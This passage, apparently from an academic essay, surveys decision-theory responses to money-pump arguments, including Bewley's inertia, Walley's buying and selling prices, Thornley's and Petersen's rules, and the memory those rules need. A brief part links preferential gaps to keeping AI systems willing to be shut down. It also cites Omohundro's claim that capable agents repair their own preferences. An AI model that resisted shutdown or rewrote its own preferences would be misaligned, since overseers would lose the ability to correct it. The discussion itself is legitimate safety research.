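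MacIver defends requiring something like a minimum gain before trading as ordinary good sense. He points out that choosing between two things you don't have is different from giving up something you have and already know how to live with. A strong enough bias toward the status quo could stop an agent from trading in a cycle even if its preferences between new options were still cyclic.

According to Gustafsson's principle, an agent that strictly prefers one option to another would still prefer it if it were made worse by some small amount. This rules out agents that avoid money pumps by preferring not to pay for anything. But the principle only constrains preferences, so an agent that requires a minimum gain before it trades can satisfy it. Such an agent prefers C with $99 to A with $100 but doesn't act on a preference that small.

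*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, an online post, challenges the principle itself. It imagines an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by less than the smallest amount anyone could pay. A trader might try to charge less by asking for $1 with some tiny probability, but there may be no physical way to produce an event that improbable. The agent would go around the cycle any number of times for free, but nobody could charge it. The post concedes that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between all three options. It also wouldn't waste much time or energy trading, since any real loss of either would outweigh its preferences.

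The last of the milder rules is to stop trading once the agent notices the loop. The philosopher Frederic Schick suggested in 1986 that a person could notice the pump and refuse to pay for any more deals. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* applies this to an earlier version of the example of the academic with the three contracts. This academic starts with the assistant professorship, pays $25 to become an associate professor and another $25 to become a full professor, then realizes what is happening and refuses to go on.

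He has stopped $50 poorer, with a job he likes less than the one he started with. By his own preferences, he should pay $25 more to get his first job back before stopping. An agent that stops after a full round loses $3 in the running example. MacIver's version of the rule rules out further trades only in the goods involved, so the agent can still deal with the 19 honest sellers. An agent with 50 separate cycles could still lose $3 on each, or $150 in all. The agent also needs enough memory to recognize that it has returned to where it began.

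### Bewley's inertia

Economists have worked out a more systematic theory of partial refusal for agents that don't know the relevant probabilities. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, removed the completeness axiom from the standard theory of choice. His agent has a whole set of probability distributions that it considers admissible. It prefers X to Y only if

EU(X) > EU(Y) on every admissible distribution.

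If X is better on some distributions and Y on others, the agent has a preferential gap between them. Bewley then added what he called the inertia assumption, under which the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that he needed this assumption because, without completeness, an agent can make a series of decisions that are inconsistent with each other.

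Inertia stops an agent with a gap between A and B from swapping A for B and then paying $1 to swap back. The agent refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer B, so it never faces the second. More generally, each trade the agent accepts raises its expected utility on every admissible distribution, so any series of accepted trades does too.

That reasoning assumes the agent's preferences are transitive. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers what it gets in each swap, so Bewley's rule allows all three swaps and the agent loses $3 as before. The rule blocks only money pumps that rely on gaps in the agent's preferences.

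People seem to behave more consistently when they can decline to choose. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods in which some subjects had to choose and others could defer at a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. A model with incomplete preferences, in which people choose an option only if it beats the others, explained that group's behaviour better than the standard model did. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) treats people's tendency to keep what they have, which psychologists usually list as an anomaly, as a reasonable response to incomplete preferences.

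### Walley's buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley gave the agent two prices for every gamble: the most it will pay to buy the gamble and the least it will accept to sell it. The agent doesn't trade at prices between the two. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates this with Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. A green ball wins €10,000, a red ball €5,000 and a black ball nothing. If Jack knows only that there are no black balls, he can safely pay up to €5,000 for the draw, since he will get at least that much back. Once he has drawn a ball but not yet seen it, he can safely sell the prize for €10,000 or more. A cautious Jack won't trade at any price in between.

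Nobody can make money by selling Jack this gamble and buying it back, because his buying price is below his selling price. But he can still lose money for certain if he pays too much for a combination of gambles. Suppose black balls are possible, and a second prize pays €9,000 for black, €5,000 for red and nothing for green. If Jack pays €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second, he spends €10,500. He gets back €10,000 if the ball is green or red and €9,000 if it is black, so he loses at least €500. Walley's theory rules this out with a condition called avoiding sure loss. However many gambles an agent buys at the highest prices it is willing to pay, there must be some outcome in which it at least breaks even.

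Walley also has a stronger condition, called coherence, which limits how much an agent can refuse. Suppose Jack will pay €5,000 for the first prize but won't sell the second for less than €6,000. The table shows what he would gain or lose on two deals.

| | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first prize for €5,000 | +€5,000 | €0 | −€5,000 |
| Sell the second prize for €5,000 | +€5,000 | €0 | −€4,000 |

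Selling the second prize for €5,000 is at least as good as the first deal, whatever the colour. Since Jack will take the first deal, he has no good reason to hold out for €6,000. If he chooses coherently, he therefore gets some of the gains that an overcautious agent would forgo.

It doesn't remove all of them. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes someone who announces two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and then offers them in quick succession. The first bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But suppose the agent thinks only that the probability of rain is between 10% and 80%.

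| | Average gain if rain is 10% likely | Average gain if rain is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Second bet | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Neither bet is good across the whole range, and Walley's rules allow the agent to refuse both. Elga thinks this is absurd, since a perfectly rational agent would take at least one. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld accepted that a rational agent may refuse both. Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall called people cowards if they would take neither side of a bet, and he replied that cowards may be rational.

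Bewley's inertia requires the agent to refuse both bets, even if it looks ahead. If the agent took the first bet, that bet would become its status quo. Adding the second would leave it with a sure $5, which is worse than the $12.50 the first bet is worth if rain is only 10% likely. The agent would therefore refuse the second bet, and it doesn't want the first by itself, so it refuses the first too. It would accept both if the trader sold them as a package.

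In a later correction, Elga acknowledged that an agent following one rule he had criticized does collect the $5. This agent judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range. If it has taken the first bet, it will take the second, because that raises its lowest expected value from −$5 to +$5. If it has refused the first, it will refuse the second. Looking ahead, it therefore compares the $5 from taking both bets with the nothing it gets from refusing both, and takes both. But this agent can rank any two options, as *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* points out, so it gets the $5 by having complete preferences. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) disagree with Elga's conclusion and argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

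### One pint of each flavour

In the original money pump, an agent that refuses the first offer keeps what it has, and the trader leaves. Dougherty's "deluxe" version removes this easy exit. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns a pint of each. A trader will offer her three deals, whatever she does about the others:

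1. Strawberry for her vanilla, plus a small fee.
2. Chocolate for her strawberry.
3. Vanilla for her chocolate.

There are eight ways she can respond.

| Outcome | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 | Vanilla | Strawberry | Chocolate | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | Paid |
| 2 | Refuse | Accept | Accept | 2 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 3 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | 0 | 1 | 2 | Paid |
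| 4 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | 1 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 5 | Accept | Refuse | Accept | 1 | 2 | 0 | Paid |
| 6 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | 2 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 7 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 2 | 1 | Paid |
| 8 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

If Jones is going to accept the second and third deals, her decision about the first is between outcome 1, which gives her an extra pint of strawberry, and outcome 2, which gives her an extra pint of vanilla and saves the fee. She prefers strawberry to vanilla by more than the fee, so she accepts. For the same reason, accepting is better if she is going to refuse one or both of the other deals (3 over 4, 5 over 6, 7 over 8). Accepting the second deal is also better whatever she does about the other two, and so is accepting the third. She therefore accepts all three and finishes with a pint of each, minus the fee.

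Jones can foresee this, but she still has no reason to refuse any particular deal. Schick's suggestion that she could stop the pump worked because refusing one offer ended the series. Here, refusing only the first deal gives her outcome 2, which she likes less than outcome 1.

Someone who refuses all three deals still does well, since they get outcome 8, which is outcome 1 without the fee. Dougherty's case shows that each refusal goes against Jones's preferences even when she takes everything else into account. The rule protects her only if she follows it for all three deals, and at each deal she would do better to make an exception.

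Dougherty assumes that Jones's decisions don't affect each other. If refusing the first deal caused her to refuse the others, and accepting it caused her to accept them, she would be choosing between outcomes 8 and 1, and she should refuse. He argues that her decisions will be independent if they don't change her later preferences and she bases each one only on her preferences. That is a fair assumption for judging whether her preferences are rational. It is less useful for predicting what happens to an agent with an exploit-blocking rule, because such an agent doesn't base its decisions only on its preferences.

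The argument also works only if Jones's preferences are separable, meaning that she prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla however much ice cream she already has. Dougherty describes another person, Smith, whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but become orderly once he has two or more. Dougherty admits he can't see how to extend the deluxe pump to Smith. The pump also fails for things an agent can't own at the same time, so the dean couldn't use it on the academic, who can hold only one professorship.

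### Choices with no default

Refusing offers doesn't help an agent that can't keep what it already has. A tenant whose lease is ending, for example, can't stay in the flat by turning down every other flat. If the agent's claim to A expired tonight and it refused every offer, it would lose the whole value of A, which could be far more than $3.

Levy discusses an argument of Gustafsson's that replaces the trader with a forced choice. The academic has no contract yet and must pick one of the three contracts. Whichever one he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are defective even when nobody is selling anything, so it doesn't matter that the academic could refuse to trade.

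Levy replies that preferences between pairs of options needn't determine what someone prefers when all three are available. He borrows an example from John Broome. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then look cowardly. Given all three options, Maurice may happily choose Rome because it looks cultured. Someone without such a reason could pick at random. The academic would then have a contract without paying for it, and could refuse every later swap the dean offered.

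An agent can also end up paying when it is forced to choose. In Gustafsson's Three-Way Money Pump, the agent first chooses one of three pairs (A− or B, B− or C, C− or A) and then takes one option from that pair. The minus sign marks an option that comes with a payment. The agent prefers that option in every pair, so it pays whichever pair it chooses, though it could have had the same thing for free by choosing differently.

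Gustafsson doesn't think this scheme would work for an exploiter. If the agent started with A, the trader might have to hand over B or C to collect the payment, and the agent might end up with something it likes better than A. An agent could also avoid paying by always taking the free option in its pair. To be sure of getting A, it would have to choose the third pair and then turn down C−, which it prefers to A.

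## Never going back to a worse option

An agent can avoid money pumps without refusing every trade, by accepting offers it likes and refusing only to go backward. People often confuse two versions of this idea. The no-buyback rule forbids an agent from taking back an item it has given up. Thornley's rule, from *There are no coherence theorems*, forbids an agent from choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Only Thornley's rule depends on the agent's preferences, and the two rules give different results even in the simplest money pump.

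### The two rules on a cycle

Suppose once more that the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, starts with A and $100, and faces the usual three offers.

| Offer | No rule | No-buyback rule | Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A, plus $1 | Accepts, has C and $99 | Accepts, has C and $99 | Accepts, has C and $99 |
| B for C, plus $1 | Accepts, has B and $98 | Accepts, has B and $98 | Refuses, keeps C and $99 |
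| A for B, plus $1 | Accepts, has A and $97 | Refuses, keeps B and $98 | Has no B to swap |

The no-buyback rule leaves the agent with B and $98. The agent likes B less than A, so it is worse off than when it started. It is even worse off than an agent with no rule that goes around the cycle once, because it would gladly have paid $1 more to swap B for A. It has lost $2 plus the value it puts on having A instead of B, and that value is more than $1.

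The rule is more useful against a trader who keeps coming back. Without it, the agent has C and no money after a hundred trades. The rule lets the agent trade only for items it has never held, so it can make at most two trades among three items, or n − 1 trades among n items. If a cycle has ten items and each swap costs $1, the agent pays at most $9. But a trader can raise this limit by adding items to the cycle, and an agent that makes all n − 1 trades always ends up with an item it likes less than the one it started with.

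The agent also has to decide what counts as the same item. If the trader ties a ribbon around A and the agent treats the result as something new, the pump can continue. If the agent treats every version of A as the same item, it will miss bargains. Suppose it sells a bicycle for $200 and the buyer later offers it back for $150. Buying it back would leave the agent with its bicycle and an extra $50, but the no-buyback rule makes it refuse. Thornley's rule allows the purchase, because a bicycle and an extra $50 is not worse than the bicycle the agent gave up.

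Thornley's rule also does better in the three-offer example. After the first trade, the agent has given up A and $100. It likes B and $98 less than that, so it refuses the second offer and keeps C and $99, which it prefers to what it started with. An agent that looks ahead gets the same result, but it has to know all three offers beforehand, while an agent with Thornley's rule only has to remember that it once had A.

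If the trader offers B a second time, the rule leaves the agent with no permitted choice. It can't take B, which is worse than the A it gave up, and it can't keep C, because it has now turned down B, which it prefers to C. In this cycle, turning down A rules out B, turning down B rules out C, and turning down C rules out A, so an agent that keeps getting offers will soon rule out every option. The only swap it could still make here is a full refund, which would return it to A and $100, but it prefers what it has.

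One could add that the agent should keep what it has whenever the rule permits nothing. It would then stay at C and $99 however often the trader came back, and the pump would fail. But it would refuse B every time despite preferring B to C, as it already did the first time. Thornley's main claim for the rule is that an agent can follow it without ever acting against its preferences. That requires the agent's strict preferences to be transitive, which rules out cycles.

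### The rule with preferential gaps

Thornley designed the rule for preferential gaps, not cyclic preferences. He wants AI systems to have these gaps because he thinks they could help keep the systems willing to be shut down, so he needs an answer to money pumps that exploit gaps.

In the simplest of these money pumps, the agent swaps A for B and then pays $1 to swap back. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A− (A with $1 less), so it may make both swaps and end up with A−.

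With Thornley's rule, the agent can still make the first swap. But once it has given up A it can't choose A−, so it finishes with either A or B and all its money, and its residual loss is zero. Refusing the second swap doesn't leave it worse off by its own preferences, since it never preferred A− to B.

The no-buyback rule would also block this pump, and so would Bewley's inertia, which stops the agent from swapping A for B in the first place. The three rules differ if, after that swap, the trader offers to return A with an extra dollar. An agent with the no-buyback rule has to refuse, and Bewley's agent has no B to trade because it never made the first swap. Thornley's agent can accept and finish with A and $101.

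### Thornley's proof

Thornley argues that agents with gaps have good reason to adopt the rule, because it makes them immune to every money pump for completeness and never requires them to change their strict preferences or act against them. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account now. He thinks the assumptions about knowledge and foresight are justified because, without them, the agent might lose through ignorance or poor reasoning rather than because of its preferences.

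Suppose the agent can either take A now or move on to a choice between B and C, where A, B and C are any three options.

1. If the agent moves on, at least one of B and C is not worse than A. Otherwise it would have foreseen that everything ahead was worse and taken A.
2. The rule forbids only options that are worse than A, so the agent still has at least one permitted choice.
3. The rule could make the agent act against a strict preference only if it forbade the option the agent preferred. Say that B is worse than A, so the agent has to take C, but it likes C less than B.
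4. By transitivity, C is then worse than A as well. Both options are worse than A, which contradicts the first step.

Thornley says the proof is easy to generalize. It does generalize, but in longer series the agent has to take the rule itself into account in its predictions. Suppose the agent can take A or pass, then take B or pass, and finally must choose between A− and B−. Suppose also that it has no preference between A and B, even when one of them is made a dollar worse. The rule lets it pass up A because B is still available, and then pass up B because A−, which is not worse than B, is still available. But by the last choice it has turned down both A and B, so the rule forbids both A− and B−. An agent that foresees this will take B when it has the chance, which doesn't go against its preferences.

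In general, the agent can start by picking a final outcome that is not worse than any other it could reach, and then head for it. Such an outcome always exists if there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's strict preferences are transitive. Nothing the agent turns down on the way can be better than this outcome, so the rule never forbids the agent from reaching it.

An agent that can always keep what it has needs even less, since it never has to know what offers are coming. Suppose its current holding is not worse than anything it has turned down or given up, which is trivially true at the start. If a trader offers something worse than an option T from the agent's past, the rule requires the agent to refuse. Refusing would go against its preferences only if it preferred the offer to its holding. But T is better than the offer, so by transitivity T would also be better than the holding,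 contradicting the assumption. The agent can therefore refuse without going against its preferences, and its holding is still not worse than anything it has passed up. The same is true if it accepts an offer that the rule permits and that is not worse than its holding.

An agent needs foresight when it can't keep what it has. For example, a tenant might swap a good flat for a short lease on another that they can't rank against it. If every flat available when the lease ends is worse than the first one, the rule forbids all of them. The tenant could have avoided this only by checking, before swapping, what would be available later.

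### Caprice and sure gains

Thornley's rule prevents losses, but an agent that follows it can still miss a sure gain. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, which is A plus a dollar. If it keeps A, it misses the extra dollar but still follows the rule. It never reached the offer of A+, so it hasn't chosen anything worse than an option it turned down.

The Caprice Rule, a stronger rule that Thornley also defends, compares whole series of trades. We can represent an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of utility functions that disagree about some options. The rule forbids a series of trades if another available series would do at least as well on every function and better on at least one. The agent can choose arbitrarily among the remaining series. In this example, it may end up with A+ or B, but not with A.

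This rule descends from the Caprice Rule, which Weatherson proposed in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. He argued that every existing decision rule for agents with a set of probabilities was incoherent, and offered this one as a more modest alternative. Elga's two bets on rain show how much an agent gains by comparing series of choices. Walley's rules allow a cautious agent to refuse both bets. The Caprice Rule doesn't, because taking both yields a sure $5 and refusing both yields nothing. The agent may still take only one, since each bet alone has an expected value above $5 at one end of the agent's range of probabilities for rain.

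Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, applies Caprice to the case of a man called Alpha, who is about to enter a machine. It will be indeterminate whether the person who comes out is him. A broker offers him an investment that will make that person rich, but Alpha would have to give up a last party now. Alpha cares only about himself. Williams values investing at 100 and refusing at 10 if the person is Alpha, and investing at −100 and refusing at −90 if it isn't. Since each choice is better on one way of settling whether the person is Alpha, Caprice permits him to invest on one occasion and refuse on another.

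Someone who chooses like this might make conflicting choices. Williams considers two ways for Alpha to avoid this. Alpha can stay undecided but keep a record of his actions so that later ones fit earlier ones, or he can make an arbitrary judgment the first time he has to act. Thornley's rule is a form of record-keeping, though critics suspect that over time it amounts to making up one's mind.

### Petersen's theorem

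In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns the idea into a formal rule and proves that it gives an agent two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it. Petersen calls an agent with both properties invulnerable. This is a stricter standard than being unexploitable, since an agent that refuses every offer is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

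The rule is called Dynamic Strong Maximality, and it applies two tests to the plans the agent could still carry out:

- Discard any plan that the agent likes less than some other available plan. Then discard any plan that it regards as exactly equal to one it has discarded.
- If several plans remain, don't choose one that did worse than another of them when the agent compared its plans earlier.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the agent first compares A, B and A−. It discards A−, which is worse than A, and may aim for either A or B. If it swaps A for B, it must then choose between B and A−. Both pass the first test, since A is no longer available and the agent has a preferential gap between B and A−. The second test rules out A− because it failed at the start, so the agent keeps B. This test only chooses between plans that have passed the first, so it never makes the agent act against its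 preferences.

Petersen requires less than full transitivity. The agent's preferences must not contain a loop in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. This condition, called Suzumura consistency after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, excludes the cycle from A to C to B to A. But it allows an agent to prefer A to B and B to C without ranking A against C.

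Under Thornley's rule, such an agent might pass up A because it could get C later, and C isn't worse than A. When it then had to choose between B and C, the rule would forbid B, which is worse than the A it passed up. The agent would have to take C even though it prefers B to C. Petersen's rule avoids this by discarding B and C at the start, since each is worse than another available option, so the agent takes A.

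Petersen then proves several results about agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences. The weakest is that even a myopic agent, applying only the first test to one choice at a time, can't be forced into a sure loss when no outcome depends on chance. A trader can take money from the agent only if the agent makes a trade it was free to refuse.

The main theorem is that Dynamic Strong Maximality makes an agent invulnerable if it uses backward induction. When the agent is uncertain about what will happen, the theorem also assumes that its preferences stay the same and that it evaluates a plan by what the plan would have it do in each contingency. Backward induction is not enough by itself, since Petersen shows that an agent that uses it with only the first test can still end up with a worse option than one it could have had.

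An agent can also be invulnerable to money pumps without backward induction. At each step, it can look ahead, pick a plan that passes both tests, start on it, and then reconsider at the next step. Philosophers call this naive choice, because the agent doesn't ask whether it will later abandon the plan. With Petersen's rule, it never has a reason to abandon the plan, because any plan that is acceptable now stays acceptable as the agent carries it out. Under uncertainty, this result holds only if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it, a condition that isn't needed with backward induction.

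So incomplete preferences don't by themselves expose an agent to sure losses or make it miss sure gains. Omohundro's argument that a capable agent will fill in the gaps in its preferences works only if they do. The theorem doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences.

### Why should past refusals matter?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson objects to the idea that an agent which has swapped A for B must then choose B over A−. The agent can no longer get A, so having given it up is a sunk cost, and it has no preference between the remaining options, B and A−. Gustafsson relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. If it would be rational to pick A− over B in a fresh choice, it is rational to do so now.

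He therefore places the mistake in the first swap. An agent that ends up with A− should regret giving up A, since its second choice only turned down B, which it didn't prefer to A−. He derives a precautionary rule that an agent should stop if continuing might leave it with something worse than it can have now and can't lead to anything it prefers. An agent that follows this rule keeps A and avoids the Single-Souring Money Pump.

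But precaution makes the agent vulnerable to a longer pump. Suppose it holds A and none of the payments is large enough to close the gap between A and B. At each step, it can accept the trader's offer and stop, or refuse and go on.

| Step | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with $1 less | Goes to step 2 |
| 2 | A with $2 less | Goes to step 3 |
| 3 | B | Goes to step 4 |
| 4 | B with $1 less | Keeps A for free |

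The agent works backward from step 4, where it might choose either option. At step 3 it therefore takes B, because refusing might leave it with B and $1 less and can't get it anything it prefers to B. Its choice at step 2 is therefore between B and A with $2 less, and it might choose either. So at step 1 it pays $1 to keep A, because refusing might leave it with A and $2 less and can't get it anything it prefers to A with $1 less. It could have kept A for free by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson calls this the Precaution Money Pump and uses it as his main argument that rational preferences must be complete.

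An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids it. If the agent turned down B at step 3, it won't accept B with $1 less at step 4, so it keeps A. If it turned down A with $1 less at step 1, it won't accept A with $2 less at step 2. So an agent that refuses the first offer can only end up with A or B, having paid nothing, and it no longer has a reason to pay as a precaution.

Gustafsson discusses a rule he calls the Conservative Approach, which is closely related to Thornley's. Under this rule, an agent that has adopted a plan follows the plan unless it prefers to do something else. He grants that, unlike some other ways of sticking to a plan, the rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. He also grants that it would block his argument if rational agents had to follow it, but he doesn't think they do.

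Suppose the agent planned to refuse everything and keep A, and has reached step 4. It never preferred that plan to the plan of ending with B and $1 less, because there is a gap between the two. It rejected the second plan only because it could have had B without paying, and that is no longer possible. Gustafsson therefore thinks the agent can rationally change course and pay the dollar. Paying would make its refusal of B at step 3 look foolish, but he thinks that doesn't affect what is rational at step 4.

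This is a reasonable objection to a claim about what rationality requires, but Thornley wants to know what advanced AI systems will do. Gustafsson argues only that the agent may abandon its plan at step 4, so an agent that always keeps A there has done nothing wrong by his standards. If it is built to break ties this way and knows this, it can predict that it will never take the soured option. It will then pass safely through both pumps.

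Gustafsson thinks that even an agent that is certain how it will break a tie would be irrational to swap A for B in the Single-Souring Money Pump. He argues that what is rational now can't depend on what the agent will actually do later, and that giving up A would be irrational if the agent went on to choose A−. But an agent that swaps A for B and reliably keeps B loses nothing. Omohundro argues that losses will drive a system to repair itself, and this agent has none, whether or not the first swap was rational.

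The objection does reveal a weakness in the defence. When the agent chooses between B and A−, its preferences give it no reason to keep B. If it forgot the rule and flipped a coin, it would lose a dollar half the time, even though neither choice by itself would go against its preferences. The rule therefore has to be part of the agent's decision procedure, and the agent has to remember what it has turned down.

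### Offers the agent doesn't expect

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming, but real agents seldom do. The researcher John Wentworth, who has argued alongside David Lorell that preference gaps lead agents into inferior strategies, thinks this is a serious problem. Small decision trees omit most of the trades an agent might be able to make, and he suspects that the defences of incomplete preferences depend on this omission.

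Unexpected offers of worse options do little harm, because an agent that can keep what it has can refuse anything worse than an option from its past. Unexpected chances to improve are harder to deal with. An agent that keeps A may never learn that taking B would have led to an offer of A+.

Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent does worse than it could have done, but it doesn't know that, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. This is convincing for a single missed offer. If people who hold B regularly get offers of A+, the agent may notice the pattern and then have a reason to change something, but it can change its forecasts rather than its preferences. Once it expects the offer, under the Caprice Rule it should not settle for A.

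Suppose instead that the agent knows only that the offer might come. In Thornley's example, the agent chooses between becoming an accountant (A) and a musician (B), and choosing music brings a small chance of becoming an accountant with an extra dollar in salary (A+). Choosing music therefore leads to either B, which isn't worse than A, or A+, which is better. Thornley argues that this doesn't require the agent to choose music. Someone who can't rank the two careers can reasonably be unable to rank accounting against a gamble that will almost certainly make them a musician, and a small chance of an extra dollar doesn't settle that. If they choose accounting, they haven't turned down anything they prefer.

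Petersen answers Wentworth more generally. The theorems make no assumption about the size or complexity of a decision tree, and chance events can represent uncertain offers. An agent with a mistaken picture of the future may choose badly, but an agent with complete preferences and the same mistaken beliefs would choose badly in the same kinds of situations. Petersen therefore blames what the agent knows, not the gaps in its preferences. Planning is no easier, though, because an agent that wants to avoid missing gains still has to compare a great many possible series of trades.

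A trader can also use chance to get around the simple form of Thornley's rule. Suppose the agent has swapped A for B, and the trader offers it a coin flip. On heads it pays $1 and gets A back, and on tails it keeps B. The agent may well have a gap between this gamble and the A it gave up, and the rule then permits it to accept. Half the time it will finish with A and $99, which the rule forbids it to choose directly. The loss isn't certain, so this isn't exploitation in the strict sense. But the agent could have flipped its own coin at the start to decide between keeping A and taking B, which would have given it the same chances of A and B without the risk of paying a dollar. To rule out the trader's gamble, the agent has to count its own coin flips among the options it has turned down.

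## The memory these rules need and whether they complete the preferences

An agent that must avoid anything worse than what it once gave up has to remember what it gave up. For example, two agents might each hold B and $100, with no preference between A and B even if a dollar is added to either. One swapped A for B, while the other has always had B. A trader offers each of them A in return for B and $1. Thornley's rule forbids the first agent from accepting, because A with $99 is worse than the A with $100 it once had, but allows the second to accept. Both agents have the same preferences, holdings and offer, so applying the rule requires a record of what they held before.

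An expected-utility maximizer doesn't need the record. It compares u(A−) with u(B) and takes whichever is higher, regardless of what it held before, unless its utility function is over whole histories. If an agent with complete and transitive preferences only ever trades up, its current holding is at least as good as everything it gave up, so it only needs to compare new options with that holding. This fails for an agent with preferential gaps, because B isn't at least as good as the A it replaced.

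### How large the record is

The simplest record is a checklist with one bit per good, showing whether the agent has given that good up. With n goods, the checklist has up to 2ⁿ possible states. That is about a million states for 20 goods and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Storage is no obstacle, since even the checklist for 300 goods fits in 38 bytes. But nobody could verify how the agent will behave by testing every state of a checklist that size.

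If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it can forget any option on the list that is worse than another option on it. Suppose the agent has declined both A and something worse, D. Anything worse than D is also worse than A, so the entry for A is enough.

Dropping every option that is worse than another on the list can greatly reduce the memory needed. Suppose jobs score from 1 to 10 for pay and from 1 to 10 for location, and the agent prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. There are 100 kinds of job, so a full checklist has about 10³⁰ states. The shortened list never needs more than ten entries, one for each pay score, because the agent can rank any two jobs with the same pay. There are only 184,756 such lists, so 18 bits are enough to store one. An agent with complete preferences would need only one entry. An agent with cyclic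 preferences can't shorten its list this way, since every option on a cycle is worse than another.

If pay and location can take any value, the number of entries has no limit, because another job can always pay slightly more in a slightly worse place. Rounding restores a limit but exposes the agent to small losses. An agent that rounds its money to the nearest dollar treats A with $99.60 as A with $100, so a trader could take 40 cents from it. But as long as its record still includes A with $100, it will refuse A with anything under $99.50, so it can't lose more than 50 cents in total.

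There are also infinitely many lotteries, since each probability of getting A rather than B makes a different option. An agent that could have randomized between A and B at any odds has turned down all of them. But it can store just A and B instead of listing every lottery, and calculate whether some mixture of the two beats whatever gamble a trader offers.

### How the record fails

Even a small record is easy to lose, and an agent that loses it can be money-pumped. Suppose the trader charges $1 for every swap between A and B, and the agent makes every swap that its preferences and Thornley's rule permit. Starting with A and $100, it pays $1 for B and then refuses to swap back. It has B and $99, which isn't worse than what it started with. But if a nightly restart wipes the record, the agent can make one swap a day. It has A and $98 after two days, and A and no money after a hundred.

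An agent that runs as several copies can be money-pumped even if it loses no data. Suppose one copy swaps a shared account's A for B. Another copy, which sees only that the account holds B, then pays $1 to swap it for A. Each copy has followed the rule according to its own record, but the account holds A again and has $1 less.

The same thing happens when an agent leaves its holdings to a successor with the same preferences but no record. The predecessor swapped A for B, and the successor swaps B for A−. Together they have lost a dollar, though neither considers what it received worse than what it gave up. Handing over the record prevents this if their preferences are the same. But if their preferences differ and the successor prefers D to A, it needs to know that D was once available, and the predecessor may have deleted D from the record.

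A record also has to describe goods by the features the chooser cares about. Suppose a tenant gives up a flat that rents for $1,000 a month, and later finds it relisted for $1,050 with a new name and new photographs. If the tenant remembers only the old name, they may take it for a different flat and move back. If they remember its rent, size and location, they will see that the new listing is worse than a flat they gave up, even if they don't realize it is the same one.

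An agent could save memory by remembering only what it gave up in its last k trades. Under the no-buyback rule, an agent with k = 2 stops the three-good cycle holding B and $98. With k = 1, the agent remembers only C when it holds B, so it buys A back and keeps cycling until its money runs out. A cycle of n goods requires a memory of n − 1 trades, and even that can fail if unrelated purchases count as trades. For example, an agent with k = 2 could forget A and C by buying a pencil and a sandwich.

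Thornley's rule has the same weakness. After the agent has swapped A for B, the trader can improve B by one cent, k times in a row. The agent accepts each time, and its memory then contains nothing but slightly worse versions of B. If k is 10, the trader has spent 10 cents and can now charge a dollar for A. The trader can keep repeating this, so for any fixed k the residual loss is the agent's whole wealth.

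The agent can avoid most of this problem by remembering the k best options it has declined, rather than the k latest. One-cent improvements to B then no longer push A out of memory. To make the agent forget something that matters, the trader needs at least k + 2 options that the agent can't rank against each other.

### Whether refusals close the gaps

Even if the record works perfectly, each option the agent turns down rules out everything worse, so its choices narrow as the record grows. Suppose A and B each come in 11 versions, with a whole number of dollars from $90 to $100, and the agent has no preference between any version of A and any version of B. At the start, it may choose either option in all 121 pairs of an A and a B. Once it has turned down both A with $100 and B with $100, it will refuse every version with less money, so it may choose either option only in the pair where both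 come with $100. Critics of the rule suspect that it still completes the agent's preferences, just more slowly than self-repair would.

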